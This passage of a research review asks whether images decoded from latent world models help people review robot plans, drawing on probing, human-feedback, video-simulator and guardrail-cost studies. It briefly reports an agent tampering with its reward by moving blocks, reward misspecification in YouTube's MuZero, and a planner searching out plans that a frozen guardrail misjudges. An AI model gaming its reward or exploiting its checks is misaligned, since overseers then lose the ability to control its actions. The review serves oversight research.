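| RecWAM | yes | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Dreamer | yes | 0.68 | 0.19 |

Hegde and colleagues fitted a decoder to the frozen LeWAM model and decoded a rollout of the block-lifting task. In the decoded pictures, the grey boxes were either missing or in the wrong place. The boxes were large, so their size can't explain these errors. The researchers think the decoder was "hallucinating" the misplaced boxes. A person who saw only the picture couldn't tell a misplaced box from a correctly placed one.

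Reconstruction doesn't reliably make distractors easy to recover from a model's latent states. Linear probes on Dreamer's latent states explained 81% of the variance in the positions of the distractor boxes on the lifting task, but only 1% on a task with a can. Dreamer may still have encoded the boxes on that task, because linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form. RecWAM, which works with codes from an image compressor, kept information about the distractors on every task, and its policy did only slightly worse than a comparison policy without a world model.

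A self-predictive model can even fail to represent the robot. Zhang and colleagues saw this on DROID, where every recording has its own room. If the encoder outputs only a code for the room, the code never changes within a recording, so a dynamics network that copies its input has zero error. Across recordings, the codes can still follow the bell curve that SIGReg pushes them toward. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough variety in the backgrounds, no penalty on the distribution of single latent states can rule this solution out. In their experiments with SIGReg alone, training came very close to this solution, with only about 1% of the variation in latent states occurring within recordings.

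A decoder fitted to such a model could draw the right room, but its placement of the arm would be a guess. It might also draw the vase correctly from the first photograph, but because the dynamics network only copies its input, every later picture would show the vase still standing, whatever the robot did.

A fixed background doesn't remove the danger. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a pushing game with several small objects. LeWorldModel, which solved Push-T in 98% of trials, succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials of this game. Probes could recover neither the pusher nor the objects from its latent states. Doubling the objects' radius made no difference, but changing the game so that actions affected more of the image raised success from 0.5% to 53.0%.

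Strohm and colleagues fixed the original model by adding an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains a small network to work out the action from two successive latent states, so the encoder has to keep the information that reveals the action. Success rose to 34.8%, and probes could again detect the pusher and the objects. Zhang and colleagues needed the same kind of loss on DROID. Designers therefore have a reason to add it even if they don't care about oversight. The loss makes the parts of the scene that the agent moves easier to read from the latent states, but it doesn't directly train the encoder to keep information about things the agent doesn't affect.

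### Comparing the pictures with what happened

The natural test is to decode a rollout, carry out the actions, and compare the decoded pictures with the real frames. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) did this with a frozen LeWorldModel and a new planner. For each step, they compared the real frame, its reconstruction (the same frame encoded and then decoded), and the decoded prediction. If the prediction differs from the reconstruction, the dynamics network has made an error. If the reconstruction differs from the real frame, they attribute the difference to the decoder.

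In Two-Room, the re-encoded frames matched the real ones almost exactly. But after the first part of the plan, the predicted dot got stuck at the wall, while the real dot went through the door and reached its goal. A reviewer who believed the predicted picture would have rejected a plan that worked. On Push-T, the decoder's images were much blurrier, and Bansal and colleagues warn against treating that blur as evidence about the world model.

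In their comparison, the encoder can also cause a difference between the real frame and the re-encoded one, by dropping the object before the decoder runs. And if the decoder's typical guess happens to be right, the comparison shows no difference. If the vase is intact in 99% of the test frames, a decoder that always draws an intact vase passes 99% of the comparisons. The test therefore has to include frames in which the vase is broken, missing or somewhere unusual, preferably in a simulator.

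A test of whether decoded pictures can be believed should include plans that fail. Zhang and colleagues decoded plans for 16 DROID recordings and scored each by how closely the planned path of the robot's hand matched the human operator's, where 0% is no better than not moving. The scores ranged from 0% to 75%. The pictures from the plan that scored 0% still show the gripper moving down towards the object. Nobody could test these plans by running them, because DROID has no simulator.

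Software can also measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoded one. This check is unreliable with plain MuZero, but latent self-prediction trains the two states to match. In three simulated environments, Maes and colleagues found that the distance jumped when objects suddenly moved to random places, but the increase was smaller and not statistically significant when an object suddenly changed colour. The check would probably detect a vase knocked across the room more readily than one that cracked in place.

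### Pictures that leave out what the latent state contains

A decoder can leave out an object that the agent clearly uses, such as the ball in Breakout, because the object is too small to affect the decoder's loss much. A 4-pixel object covers 0.04% of a 96-by-96-pixel image.

One remedy is to give the object's pixels a larger weight $w$ in the decoder's loss:

$$\frac{1}{9{,}216}\Big[\sum_{i\notin B}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2+w\sum_{i\in B}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2\Big]$$

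where $B$ is the set of pixels that the object covers. With $w=2{,}303$, the 4 pixels count as much as the other 9,212 together. Somebody has to mark the object in the training images, which is easy in a simulator and laborious elsewhere.

The other remedy is to skip the pixels and score each object with its own probe, as Maes et al., Strohm et al., Hegde et al. and Zhang et al. did. A probe's target is a position or an angle, so a small ball counts as much as a wall. Hegde et al. tested their probes on separate episodes and also fitted them to shuffled targets, to check that the probes weren't scoring well by chance.

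If a probe detects the vase in the latent state but the picture doesn't show it, the decoder is at fault, and the reviewer can display the probe's estimate next to the picture. If a nonlinear probe with plenty of training data can't detect the vase either, the latent state probably doesn't contain that information.

Both remedies require someone to name the object, but they can do so after the robot is in use. If people start to worry about vases then, they can fit a new probe to the existing latent states without retraining the robot, as long as the encoder has preserved information about vases.

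### Pictures that show what the plan ignores

Even an accurate picture can show things that hardly affect the planner's score, as in the earlier goal-picture example. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working variants of LeWorldModel on Push-T. Linear probes explained 89% or 90% of the variance in the scene's state for all four, but planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel's Two-Room experiment, confirms that a linear probe recovers the dot's position almost perfectly and concludes that the representation isn't what limits performance there.

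These results show that readable information does not always lead to good plans. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to showing that a planner can fail to use visible information. They used only H-JEPA's level-1 model for planning and changed only the latent space in which distance to the goal was measured. A given sequence of actions therefore produced the same level-1 pictures in both versions. In the four-room game, a two-level model succeeded in 9.3% of trials when distance was measured at level 1 and in 38.7% when it was measured at level 2.

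Level 2 had lost some of the information about the blue dot. A reviewer could therefore see the dot clearly in the level-1 pictures while the planner gave it less weight in choosing the route. Losing that information probably helped in this game, since the blue dot doesn't matter. But a vase could drop out of the planner's score in the same way and still appear in the picture.

Models trained with reconstruction have the same weakness, because their planners and policies usually take latent states as input too. Hegde and colleagues' version of Dreamer is an exception. It scores each candidate plan by the pixel error between the decoded final image and a picture of the goal, so the decoded image determines the choice. But each object then affects the score roughly in proportion to the pixels it covers, so a small vase has almost no effect.

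To find out whether the planner uses what the picture shows, researchers can alter the latent state and see what changes. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, did the first half of this with two Atari world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, which are trained to generate images. A linear probe gives a direction $w$ in the hidden state along which its estimate of an object's position increases. The intervention replaces the state $z$ with

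$$z'=z+\alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. The models' predictions changed along with the shifts, which is evidence that the models use this information to predict.

For a reviewer, the test would need a second half, in which the planner starts again from $z'$.

| | The plan changes | The plan stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The picture changes** | The planner probably uses what the picture shows | The picture may show something that the planner ignores |
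| **The picture stays the same** | The planner probably uses something that the decoder doesn't draw | The shift had no visible effect on either |

The shift has to be one that should change the plan, such as moving a heavy vase into the robot's path. If the vase only moves from one corner to another, the route shouldn't change, so an unchanged plan would prove nothing. The shift also has to be small enough that $z'$ still resembles the latent states of real scenes, because otherwise the picture and the plan could both change just because $z'$ is unrealistic. The direction $w$ may also carry information besides the vase's position, so it would be wise to repeat the test with photographs in which the vase has actually been moved.

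No published study seems to have checked the picture and the plan together in this way. The check would take little computation, since it needs no retraining and LeWorldModel makes a complete plan in under a second.

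## Experiments in which people judge predicted behaviour

An accurate picture of a plan prevents accidents only if it helps the person looking at it make better decisions. In several experiments, people, or programs in their place, have judged predicted behaviour. They mostly labelled imagined behaviour to teach an agent what to avoid, or scored videos to compare robot policies. They rarely had to approve or veto a particular plan, which is the task in the vase example.

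### Labels for behaviour that has not happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method meant to let an agent learn about unsafe states without visiting them. ReQueST first trains a world model on recorded behaviour. It then generates imaginary trajectories, a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels. This cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with the reward model. The agent acts only after that, by planning with the world model and the learned rewards.

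Each trajectory $\tau$ is chosen to maximise

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the world model and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. $J$ is one of four criteria, and ReQueST generates a trajectory for each. The last column describes what they produced in Car Racing, a video game seen from above.

| What $J$ maximises | Purpose | Result in Car Racing |
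| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement among several reward models | Get labels that will change the predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Find bad behaviour that the reward model rates highly | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Negative predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe states | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Distance from trajectories already labelled | Add variety | The car stands still |

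For the robot with the box, maximising predicted reward would probably produce the straight route, which the user could label unsafe before any vase broke.

Reddy and colleagues used three tasks to compare ReQueST with baselines that collected labels only on real trajectories. In one task, classifying handwritten digits from MNIST, the training environment contained the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment contained 0 to 4. ReQueST classified the test digits much better than the baselines, but its image generator had been trained on all ten digits.

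In the 2D navigation task, a point has to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The point starts far from the trap during training and close to it during testing. The baselines never encountered the trap while collecting labels, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

The navigation result is striking, but it provides little evidence about decoded rollouts, because the states were plain coordinates, the researchers wrote the dynamics by hand, and each query was a single jump to any point on the map. The benefit came from asking about places the agent had not been.

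Car Racing is the only one of the three tasks in which a learned model predicted sequences of images. ReQueST beat the baselines there too, mostly because the baselines rarely left the road and so collected few unsafe examples. When Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on the other two tasks under the same conditions as in training, it did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse.

The labels in these experiments came from simulated users, which are programs with access to the correct answers, rather than from people. The results therefore show what good labels on imagined behaviour can achieve, but not that people can provide them.

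### Real people and a 3D arena

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with people. Their agent sees an arena in first person and has to eat three apples. In one version it can fall off the edge, and in the other it can bump into two red blocks. The distance between the blocks sets the agent's reward, so moving them is a form of reward tampering.

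Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arenas, which produced about 15,000 recordings for the world model. Judging the imagined behaviour took far less work, about 10 hours in total. In each round, one contractor drew a curve for each short clip to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The first round had 500 clips and the second had 200.

In the version with the edge, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than R2D2, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training falls happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. But its agent ate only two of the three apples on average, while R2D2 ate all three. In the version with the red blocks, R2D2 barely attempted the task and moved the blocks instead, while ReQueST's agent still collected apples.

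Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model and collected new curves. The agent was about as safe as before. Evidently, people could teach it to keep away from the edge even though the model's training data contained no falls, because they could mark the approach to the edge as bad. There may be less warning before a vase breaks. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where safe states are very close to unsafe ones, and suggest training with plastic cups.

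The instructions to contractors would be dangerous in a review of real plans, because a clip that is too blurry to follow should count against a plan when someone is deciding whether a robot may proceed. Contractors had to give such a clip a 0, the same score as for a clip with no apple in view. They gave the minimum score of −10 only when a hazard was visible.

Rahtz and colleagues wanted to check the finished agent before deployment by watching its rollouts, but their world model wasn't good enough. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long rollouts sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. They did find rollouts useful after a failure. Once, the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. One of the rollouts it had rejected went to the apple, so the world model had predicted that option correctly and the reward model had failed to respond to it. A log of MuZero's search would also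 list the rejected actions and their low values, but it wouldn't show that one of them led to an apple.

### How well people can judge decoded clips

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used Car Racing again, this time with real users. They argue that software can't replace the user, because the game's reward function doesn't apply to images generated by a world model. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier Car Racing result.

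In their method, DROPJ, the user drives the car inside the world model for about five minutes in total, going off the road on purpose now and then. This replaces ReQueST's search for informative trajectories, which took more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip. The user then compares 500 pairs of short clips, first indicating whether each is safe and, if both are, which is better. The reward model $\hat r$ turns the summed rewards of two clips, $R_0$ and $R_1$, into a probability that the user prefers the first:

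$$P=\frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}}$$

The training target for $P$ is 1 if only the first clip is safe, and 0.75 if both are safe but the first is better. A target of 0.75 is met exactly when $R_0-R_1=\ln 3\approx1.1$, whereas a target of 1 keeps pushing the two rewards further apart, so safety outweighs speed in the learned reward. Over ten test drives, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences, but it covered less track than with the better of two plain-preference methods.

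Two people labelled the same 600 pairs of clips, which gives a rare measure of how readable such clips are. Both skipped 172 pairs (29%), for reasons that included hallucinated images and ambiguous driving. Among the pairs both people answered, they disagreed on 6 of 293 (about 2%) when at least one clip was unsafe and 22 of 97 (about 23%) when both were safe.

So these two people nearly always agreed about a visible hazard, but their agreement doesn't show that the clips were accurate predictions. A reviewer who has to decide on a particular plan also can't skip 29% of cases without holding up the robot. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes about hazards by deliberately reversing labels on unsafe pairs. Every method had broken down by the time the share of wrong labels passed 15%.

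### The step that needs a decoder

DROPJ's dynamics network and reward model both work on latent states, so its planner uses no images. The decoder runs only when the user drives or compares clips. Without a decoder, the agent could still plan, but the user would have nothing to judge.

The agent in Rahtz and colleagues' system needs the decoder as well, because its reward model takes decoded images as input. Each round of planning compares 128 rollouts of 100 steps, so it decodes 12,800 images. An episode that lasts about 15 seconds in the game took 15 minutes to compute on 50 machines. Computing rewards from latent states, as DROPJ does, avoids the need to decode images during planning.

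People can still teach a decoder-free agent by labelling real recordings, which the encoder can turn into latent states. Reddy and colleagues' baselines were taught this way, but in the navigation task they never learned about the trap. To teach a robot not to break vases, somebody would have to film one breaking a vase, or at least coming close to a vase. The label would also be useless if the encoder gave a broken vase and an intact one the same latent state, because the reward model would then give both the same reward.

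### Videos from a separate world model

Many robot policies have no rollouts to decode, because they turn camera images directly into actions. Researchers preview such a policy's behaviour by connecting it to a separate video model. The policy chooses an action, the video model generates the next camera images, and the policy responds to them. A decoder-free planner could be tested the same way, since its encoder accepts images.

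In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind had people score eight-second predicted videos of a two-armed robot as successes or failures, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The scores ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, but success rates were lower in the videos than in reality. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, also finds that such videos help to rank policies even when the predicted success rates are wrong. This gives a reviewer only limited reassurance, because a video model can rank policies correctly and still mispredict what a robot will do on a particular run.

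The same study has the most encouraging result for safety. The team edited hazards into photographs of the scene and let the policy act in the video model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors inside. The robot did both again when the team rebuilt the scenes with props. These are examples, and the team didn't measure how many unsafe actions the videos failed to show. In another video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

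*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, points out that a viewer of a generated video has to judge both whether the robot succeeded and whether the video is believable. A policy looks better than it is if the video shows a success where the real robot would fail.

Automated judges have the same difficulty. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) instructs a Gemini model to penalise three errors: objects that move without real contact, objects that keep sliding towards the goal after the gripper lets go, and sudden jumps to the finished state. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its judge, GPT-4o, scored success less well when it was also given the wrist camera's view, which contained more artefacts.

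Automated judges trained on human scores can come close to matching people's judgements. On a four-level scale, the judge in *GigaWorld-1* (2026) gave the same score as people on 88% of more than 5,000 videos and was two levels off on less than 1%. But the scores it learned from covered only task success and video quality. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses a still narrower test, in which GPT-4o gives a 1 if the robot completed the instruction and a 0 if it didn't. Like the critic in *Verify2Act*, GPT-4o would pass a robot that hit the vase while delivering the box.

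### What a replay says about the agent

Some systems replay a finished plan in a simulator instead. *SHRIMP* (2026) lets users try a robot's plan in a physics-based copy of the scene to see, for example, whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin falls in. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) builds the copy automatically from the robot's own map of the room. After a plan has run, software lists everything that changed, and a language model checks the list for harm. A broken vase would be easier to notice in such a list than in a blurry picture.

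The copy contains only what the map contains, so it will not show a vase breaking if the robot's cameras missed that vase. PerceptTwin's set of skills also lists breaking only as a deliberate act that requires a free hand, with no entry for knocking something over with a box.

A replay shows what the simulator predicts, which may differ from what the agent predicts. This can help if the reviewer only wants to protect the vase, because the agent's model may have left the vase out. In that case, a good independent forecast is more useful than a perfect view of the agent's own. A simulator may also be fast enough to check the agent's chosen plan even if it is too slow to compare thousands of candidates.

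The replay can't show why the agent chose the route, or whether its plan relied on a mistake. Suppose the agent predicts a delivery at step 20, but the replay shows the box stuck against a heavy vase. Either the agent's model or the simulator is wrong, and the reviewer has a reason to stop the robot even without knowing which. With a self-predictive model, software can make this comparison at every step by encoding the simulator's images and measuring their distance from the latent states the agent predicted. With plain MuZero, such distances are unreliable, so comparing predicted rewards is safer.

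A small distance is weak evidence of safety. If the encoder doesn't represent the vase, the distance stays small even when the simulator shows the vase broken, so the reviewer still has to look at the images. Also, an agent that replans after every action may abandon the actions the simulator replayed. A fairer test lets the agent respond to the simulator's images as it acts, as the Gemini Robotics Team did.

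Disagreement between predicted and actual motion can also be informative. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that shows a language model the planned path of a robot's gripper before anything moves. In free space the robot follows the preview closely, so a deviation almost always means that it has touched something. Because this warning comes only after contact, it may be too late to protect a fragile object such as a vase.

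### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have tested whether reviewers catch more of an agent's bad plans when they see decoded rollouts with the plans than when they see the plans alone. Two experiments tested similar questions.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people a DreamerV3 agent that failed to make coffee in a simulated kitchen. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. About half also saw a generated image next to each snapshot, showing how the world would have had to look for the agent to act correctly. This group was significantly better at identifying what had gone wrong, but also trusted the agent more, which could make a reviewer less careful. However, participants were explaining failures that had already happened, and the images came from an additional model trained to predict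 backwards in time.

Gauthier and colleagues asked people to predict whether plans would succeed. In one condition they saw a video of the plan running in PerceptTwin, and in the other they saw only a 3D scan of the scene. The simulation improved accuracy by up to 18% on average for plans containing an impossible step, such as a one-armed robot picking up every block before putting any down. For these plans the simulation could display an error message, so the improvement may not have come from the images. The images also came from the simulator rather than from the agent.

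A direct test would take one agent with a decoder and collect plans whose real outcomes are known, including some that break things the reward ignores. One group of reviewers would see the actions, rewards and values. A second would also see the decoded rollout, and a third would see a replay from a separate simulator instead of the decoded rollout. The researchers would count the harmful plans each group approved and the harmless ones it rejected. About 150 independent judgments of harmful plans per group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 75% in the true rate of catching them. That is a modest number compared with the 700 clips that Rahtz and colleagues' contractors judged in 10 hours.

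## Where these models are used, and the dispute over how much the loss matters

MuZero's first full-scale commercial use was compressing videos for YouTube. A mistake there wastes data or makes a video look worse, and people can check the finished file. A robot or car can do damage before anyone sees the result, so it matters more that people can't view the model's predictions as images. Researchers disagree about what could take the place of such images.

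### Video compression on YouTube

A video encoder has to decide how strongly to compress each frame. In VP9, a format that YouTube uses widely, it does this by choosing a whole number from 0 to 255. A low number preserves more detail but uses more bits, which leaves fewer for later frames. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, had MuZero choose these numbers under a limit on the video's bitrate. They measured quality as

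$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the compressed ones.

The agent gets a single reward at the end of each video, which depends on whether it did better than its own earlier attempts:

$$R=\begin{cases}\operatorname{sgn}(P-\bar P)&\text{if }O\le 0\text{ and }\bar O\le 0\\[2pt]\operatorname{sgn}\big(\max(\bar O,0)-\max(O,0)\big)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

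$P$ is the PSNR, $O$ is the amount by which the bitrate exceeds the limit, and the bars mark running averages over earlier attempts at the same video with the same limit. The function sgn gives 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The agent therefore learns to stay within the limit first and to improve quality second.

A value in this system is hard to interpret. If ties are ignored, 0.4 means a 70% chance of beating the earlier attempts, but those attempts could have been good or bad. The prediction network also has four outputs in ordinary units: the quality and size of the last frame, and the expected quality and bitrate of the whole video. Mandhane and colleagues added them to help the network learn how encoding works, and found them crucial for the search. A person could read them at every imagined step without a decoder. They're also more useful here than a picture, because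 nobody can tell from a frame that a file will be 3% over its limit.

In the final tests, though, the agent did not search, because searching at every frame would have been too slow. It took the number with the highest probability in its policy prior, so there were no imagined steps to read. It had used search only during training, with 200 simulations per decision.

People can check the compressed video instead. Software can measure its size and quality before anyone watches it, and can compress the original again if something is wrong. Mandhane and colleagues measured both on 3,062 five-second clips, each compressed at nine bitrate limits, with libvpx, the standard VP9 software, as the baseline. VMAF is a quality measure meant to match human perception more closely than PSNR does.

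| Controller | Change in bits for the same PSNR | Change in bits for the same VMAF | Over the limit | Over by more than 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| libvpx | baseline | baseline | 64.00% | 6.13% |
| MuZero | −4.72% | −0.53% | 20.34% | 2.04% |
| MuZero, also rewarded for saving bits | −6.28% | −1.88% | 16.10% | 2.25% |
| MuZero with a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit | +256.37% | +195.12% | 25.83% | 25.49% |

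The savings are much smaller when measured by VMAF. The agent was rewarded for PSNR, so viewers may not notice part of its improvement.

DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. In *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, Kahn (2022) cites a DeepMind researcher as saying that the system was used on most YouTube videos.

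Kahn also describes a failure that resembles the broken vase. Viewers of a slideshow care about the still images, but MuZero often allocated more bits to the transitions, where more changes between frames. The reward didn't represent what viewers look at. YouTube's engineers discovered the flaw and added hard-coded rules for slideshows. Discovering it in use was acceptable because a blurry slide does little harm and is easy to see.

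According to Kahn, the US Air Force said in late 2020 that it had used an open-source version of MuZero to control the radar of a modified U-2 spy plane during a simulated strike. DeepMind took no part in the project. Kahn does not say how much of the system's plans the crew could see.

### Robots and cars that plan with JEPA models

V-JEPA 2 planned for real robot arms, but the published tests were picking and placing in two laboratories. A more recent model, LeWAM, can either plan or act directly from a learned policy. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that the model raised planning success over earlier JEPA models from 28.6% to 89.7% on contact-heavy tasks, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. It was also competitive with established methods at imitating demonstrations, including on physical robots. LeWAM is apparently the model whose decoded pictures misplaced two grey boxes in Hegde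 and colleagues' tests. When it acts directly from its policy, there is no plan to decode.

*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) tested JEPA planning for cars on a driving benchmark. The planner received a real later observation from the recorded drive as its goal, and compared 256 candidate paths in 0.8 seconds. It ended up 4.0 metres from goals that were 20 metres away on average, or 2.8 metres with 8,192 candidates. An error of 4 metres can put a car in the wrong lane. With 256 candidates, the benchmark score was 84.1 without its safety multipliers and 67.3 with them, so some paths that otherwise scored well must have done badly on safety. With 8,192 candidates, the scores were 86.5 and 72.9.

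This is a test of the world model and some way from a working driving system, since a car on a real road has no photograph from a few seconds in the future. A car's plan is still easier to review than a robot arm's, because each candidate is a path that software can draw on a map and compare with the lanes and the vehicles it has detected. But the reviewer can't read the world model's predictions of what those vehicles will do, because they remain in the latent state.

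Commercial plans are more ambitious. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes AMI Labs, which LeCun founded in Paris and launched in January 2026, as building world models for drones, robotaxis and other autonomous machines. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes LeCun as saying that the models are meant for any situation where an intelligent system has to "run something physical". It isn't clear whether any company already sells a machine that plans with a JEPA model, or how its developers would let people check the machine's plans.

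### LeCun's case for leaving out detail

LeCun avoids reconstruction because he considers most of a scene either irrelevant or impossible to predict. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of his position paper of that year, gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate other cars but not the position of each leaf on roadside trees. A JEPA model's encoder may drop whatever is difficult to predict.

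*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the same idea with examples from physics. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume, ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. A model that had to predict each molecule would fail. A video model that has to predict each pixel has a similar problem, because nobody knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over all possible frames.

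This is a good argument about prediction, and the experiments with moving backgrounds support it. But a detail that is hard to predict can still matter. A reviewer needs to know that a vase will break, which may be easy to predict, but doesn't need to know where each shard will land, which nobody can predict. An encoder that dropped the positions of the shards and kept the breakage would serve both prediction and review.

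JEPA training puts some pressure on the encoder to keep the vase in its representation. Two of the four training criteria in Meta AI's preview reward the encoder for keeping as much information about its input as possible, and a standing vase is easy to predict. In this respect a JEPA model is a better candidate for review than MuZero. However, LeWorldModel lost most of the information about its gripper's rotation despite the SIGReg penalty. LeCun's design also includes a module that primes perception to extract what is relevant to the current task, and in a robot that delivers boxes, this module could remove the vase from the representation.

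LeCun's argument that pictures are a poor medium for prediction doesn't show that they are a poor medium for review. An agent can plan in a latent space and still have a decoder that needs little compute for the plans that somebody wants to see. LeCun's own lecture slides include reconstructions from a separately trained decoder for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The YouTube system gives better grounds for doubting pictures, because its important quantities were numbers that no frame would show, but it is hard to find a better medium than a picture for reviewing what happens to a visible object such as a vase.

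### A cost term for the vase

LeCun doesn't rely on a person looking at the plan. In his slides, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, proposes a planner that minimises a task cost together with "guardrail" costs, which are fixed terms that penalise dangerous states. The guardrails apply to every predicted state along the way, so the planner minimises something like

$$J(a^1,\dots,a^H)=C_{\text{task}}(s^H)+\sum_{k=1}^{H}C_{\text{guard}}(s^k)$$

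According to the slides, guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction". The proposal has advantages over human review, since software can compute a guardrail cost for every step of every candidate plan, many times a second, whereas a person can look at a few plans at most.

But the cost is a function of the latent state, so if an intact vase and a broken one have the same latent state, they have the same cost. Suppose the task cost is minus the value of the route, so it is −0.942 for the straight route and −0.914 for the detour. Suppose also that the guardrail adds $\lambda b$ to the cost at the end of the route, where $b$ is the estimated probability that the vase is broken and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty.

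| What the final latent state records about the vase | $b$ after the straight route | $b$ after the detour | Penalty $\lambda$ needed to make the robot take the detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its exact condition | 1 | 0 | more than 0.028 |
| A weak trace of its condition | 0.55 | 0.45 | more than 0.28 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | no penalty is large enough |

In the last row, the guardrail adds the same amount to both routes, so the robot breaks the vase however large the penalty is. In the middle row, a large penalty works, but it would probably also make the robot avoid harmless routes whose latent states slightly resemble those with a broken vase.

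So the designers have to make sure that the latent state records the vase, for example by training the encoder partly on the guardrail's error. To do this, they have to think of vases beforehand, just as they would to add a penalty to the reward.

The guardrail also has to evaluate the states it receives correctly. Byrnes (2023) examines this difficulty in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's position paper calls for a hard-wired cost that never changes. Some parts of that cost are easy to measure, such as battery level or excessive force on the robot's body. A force sensor might register a collision with a heavy cabinet but not one that knocks over a light vase.

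Other ingredients, such as whether nearby people are in pain, need a learned judgement. Byrnes imagines having people score video frames, training a network to reproduce their scores, and then freezing the network. One reply points out that LeCun's cost module receives latent states instead of video. Byrnes answers that this may make labelling harder, because people can't read the latent states they are supposed to label.

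For the vase, people could label real photographs and let the encoder convert them, provided that the model's predicted latent states resemble encoded ones.

Byrnes raises a second problem that is harder to avoid. The cost function is supposed to stay fixed while the encoder keeps learning. If an update changes how the latent state represents a broken vase, the fixed guardrail will still respond to the old pattern. Another commenter suggests updating the world model slowly, or only between versions of the system, so that people have time to adjust everything that depends on it. That seems workable for a delivery robot, though the robot would learn little while in use.

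The same commenter proposes separate networks that translate latent states into text people can understand. These networks would also be decoders, so the limits on what a decoder can recover would apply to them.

Planning can also make a learned guardrail more likely to fail. Byrnes argues that the agent will search out inputs on which the frozen network is wrong. Suppose the guardrail misses 1% of the plans that break the vase, and the planner compares 300 such plans. If the errors are independent, the chance that the guardrail misses at least one is $1-0.99^{300}\approx0.95$. The planner will then prefer that plan if it is faster than the safe ones. Real errors aren't independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but a guardrail that looks reliable on random plans may do much worse on the plans the planner selects. This is less of a problem for a human reviewer, as long as the planner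 doesn't use the reviewer's verdicts to search again.

The use of MuZero at YouTube shows that a constraint can be hard to meet even when software can measure it exactly. The best version exceeded the bitrate limit in 16% of cases. The version with a weighted penalty, which is closest in form to the guardrail cost in LeCun's proposal, was difficult to tune and usually either far exceeded the limit or left much of the allowed bitrate unused. The comparison is loose because this version learned from the penalty during training and didn't apply it while planning.

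LeCun's slides list several of these difficulties as unsolved, including how to learn cost modules and how to prevent bad plans where the world model is inaccurate. "Safe by construction" is therefore a goal of the research programme. In a 2026 lecture, he still described abstract world models as crucial to safe action, according to Brown University (2026).

### Would the model contain concepts that people recognise?

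A more optimistic view is that advanced world models will be readable even though nobody trained them to produce pictures. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that being able to fully read and edit an AI's world model would be enough to make the AI safe, even if its plans and goals stayed opaque. For instance, people could discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on top of it, with a goal defined in terms of the concepts found in it.

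Ruthenis gives two main reasons to think that this is achievable. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the most efficient ways to summarise the world depend mostly on the world rather than on the learner. If so, different learners should arrive at similar concepts, such as "tree", and many of these would be familiar to us. The other is that many parts of an advanced AI have to use the same world model, which requires the model to store its concepts in a consistent format. A researcher who worked out that format could read all the concepts at once.

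Ruthenis acknowledges that the evidence so far is mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower reflected the change, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower. Ruthenis suspects that a unified world model may become useful only at a higher level of ability.

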